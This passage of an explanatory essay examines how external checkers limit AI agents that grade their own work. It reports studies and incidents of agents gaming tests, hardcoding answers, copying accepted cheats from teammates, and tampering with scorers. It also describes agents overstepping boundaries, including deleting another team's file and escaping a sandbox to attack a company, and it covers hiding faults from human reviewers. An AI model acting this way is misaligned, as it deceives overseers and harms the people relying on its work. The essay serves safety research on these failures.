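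Self-checking can still be useful despite this limit. On the Countdown number puzzles, anyone who does the arithmetic can tell a right expression from a wrong one, so TV is close to 1 and both error rates can be close to 0. Outside evidence helps most when the agent's own evidence is poor at distinguishing good work from bad.

### Easy tasks and badly written criteria

An external checker can give a correct verdict on a worthless task. In the Atari experiments, the researchers chose the games, so the agents could not switch to easier ones. But if a developer rewarded an agent every time the sealed audit accepted a submission, the agent could resubmit the same program each round and earn the reward almost every time, because the audit only rejects programs that are clearly worse. Pu and colleagues screened tasks before training, which removes tasks without a stable answer but can still admit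 trivial ones.

Specification gaming also remains possible, because a checker the agent cannot alter may still apply a bad criterion. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation organisation METR described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR reported that the models showed they knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring kinds of flaw in the tests researchers use to grade agents.

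Hidden tests, a common remedy, may catch less cheating than expected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while a language model that judged the work was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating.

How often agents take such opportunities varies greatly between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, each run several times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The test counts tampering with the scorer and overstepping boundaries as cheating,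 as well as exploiting a bad criterion. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

These rates depend on the scenarios as well as the models. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same model cheated 11 percent of the time and Grok 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two tests rank these models in roughly the same order, but a developer could not apply either test's rates directly to another task.

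Even a low rate of cheating can matter. Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, notes that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of independent opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities.

### When a mistaken pass spreads

If a checker wrongly accepts one agent's work, other agents may learn from the mistake. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems where one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The checker accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so it rejected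 honest work and accepted cheating.

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of each member's code, with a label showing whether the checker had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Agents in live teams might cheat together only because a problem is easy to cheat on. Other experiments ruled this out by planting the cheat in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of its 84 attempts with an accepted cheat in view, and reported the faulty test every time.

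The accepted cheat may spread because it shows agents a method that works, or because acceptance looks like permission. Evidence supports both explanations. Telling agents that the checker would accept code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without an example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96 to 68 percent. That is still high, which suggests that the method itself matters too.

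Catching a cheat therefore did not stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and wrongly approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would help.

The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, even though the agents now had an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were then 39 and 32 percent.

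Warnings worked best before the checker had accepted anything. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the example carried no label, compared with 82 percent if the checker had accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. That would catch many cheats, but an agent that solved the problem properly and added one special case for the faulty test would still pass every hidden test that used other inputs.

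The experiments have limits. All of them used programming problems with a deliberately faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the data came from one model. The effect also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat spread on one problem, but no agent cheated on the other.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. tbreak describes a group of agents that had honestly solved 37 mathematical proof problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, but they had no way to stop it.

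The cause of the cheating is harder to identify in such cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to share ways of deceiving a scoring program. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

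### Errors that the agent and the checker share

An outside checker helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent's tests miss 20 percent of its failures and an external checker also misses 20 percent. Only 4 percent of failures get past both if their mistakes are independent, but the full 20 percent do if they misunderstand the task in the same way. On the shop's search page, for example, an agent and a checker might both count two listings as duplicates only if the names match exactly, and so overlook the same kettle listed under two spellings.

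If the checker is a second copy of the agent's model, it is likely to share such assumptions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks. Each model saw the instructions and could explore the task's environment. The researchers then ran each checker on hidden solutions, some valid and some not.

The checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. In one banking task, an agent wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless tool for looking up a customer's past disputes. Its checker rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that tool.

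When the agents tested their own checkers, they often missed such errors. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers, chosen to explain failures they had already seen. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that fit its mistaken rule. In the other eight, it had never gotten the checker to accept a correct solution.

These checkers were too strict, while the Atari agents' tests were too easy to pass. Both failures could come from agents building tests around the solution they have in mind. Such tests tend to pass the agent's own work, even when it is flawed, and fail valid work that takes a different form.

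Checkers written for established benchmarks also have faults. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because of confirmed defects in their checking procedures. In 35 of these, the software that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. Such a checker can accept untested work even when the agent has no control over it.

### Influence on the checker

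Taking away an agent's power to grade itself can give it a reason to tamper. A self-grading agent can give itself full marks, so it gains nothing by tampering with the reward process. Once an external checker controls the criterion and the verdict, the agent can get an undeserved pass only by exploiting the checker's mistakes or influencing the checker.

This is reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. The agent might edit the scoring program, gain access to the hidden tests or corrupt the results before they reach the checker. Unlike an inflated grade, each of these actions crosses a boundary that the developer can state in advance.

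An external checker still depends on a boundary that agents cannot cross. Atinafu and Cohen assume that their agents cannot bypass the operating system's restrictions, and note that their logs can miss files read by a separate process. More capable agents have already crossed boundaries of this kind. Faisal reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board.

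Models fairly often try to break the rules of a test even without such an escape. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder. Cheating here includes any step outside a task's permitted scope, not only attacks on the scoring. AISI describes its estimates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

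An agent can influence a human checker without breaking into anything. It can hide a fault in a long report, send work when the reviewer is busy, or learn which explanations people find convincing. In Zhou's mathematics experiments, training made wrong answers more persuasive to an unchanged judge. Checkers can reduce this risk by gathering evidence themselves. A maintainer who runs forty searches on the shop's page has less need to rely on the agent's explanation.

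### The cost to open-ended learning

Designers let an agent set its own goals partly because they cannot list every useful goal in advance. For the same reason, it is hard for them to supply an external criterion for each goal. If a household robot decides to learn how to balance mugs in a tower, there may be no written rule for what counts as success. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that when a program changes constantly, a person cannot write a complete new specification after every edit.

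A developer could avoid the problem by allowing only goals that already have a trusted criterion. The robot could then practise putting mugs away but not building towers. A person could instead write a criterion for each new goal, but the agent could then explore only as fast as people could write criteria.

Even a sound criterion can block changes that lower the score at first but help later. In the longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, the audit rejected all 19 programs that the agent submitted after the second acceptance, because each scored well below the current one. This kept the program's score at 13.8. The unprotected run reached 18.1 at one point, although it ended at 12.2. One run of each kind is too few to tell whether any rejected program would have led to a better one. But a new strategy often performs badly at first, and a rule against clear setbacks prevents the agent from developing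 it.

A criterion that is too narrow does more damage. Yin and colleagues found that 88 to 96 percent of the wrongly rejected solutions in the records they analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. An agent trained with such a checker would never get a reward on that task. A checker that accepted only the expected method would train the agent to avoid all others.

One compromise is to let the agent propose a criterion and have someone else test it before work begins. The test could follow the screening that Yin and colleagues applied to their benchmark. The examiner would run the proposed checker on several different valid solutions, ordinary failures, and deliberate cheats. The examiner would also remove one of the checker's rules at a time to see whether any verdict changed. If removing a rule changes no verdict, either the rule is unnecessary or the examples are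 too limited to test it. This works for a new goal of a familiar kind, but if nobody has reached the goal before, the examiner may have no valid solution to try.

Another option is to let the agent explore freely with its own goals and tests, and to apply the outside check only before a new version replaces the old one. The sealed audit works this way. The robot could practise building towers indefinitely, while an external checker made sure that it could still put mugs away without breaking them. This check needs no criterion for a good tower, but it also provides no outside evidence that the robot is getting better at building one.
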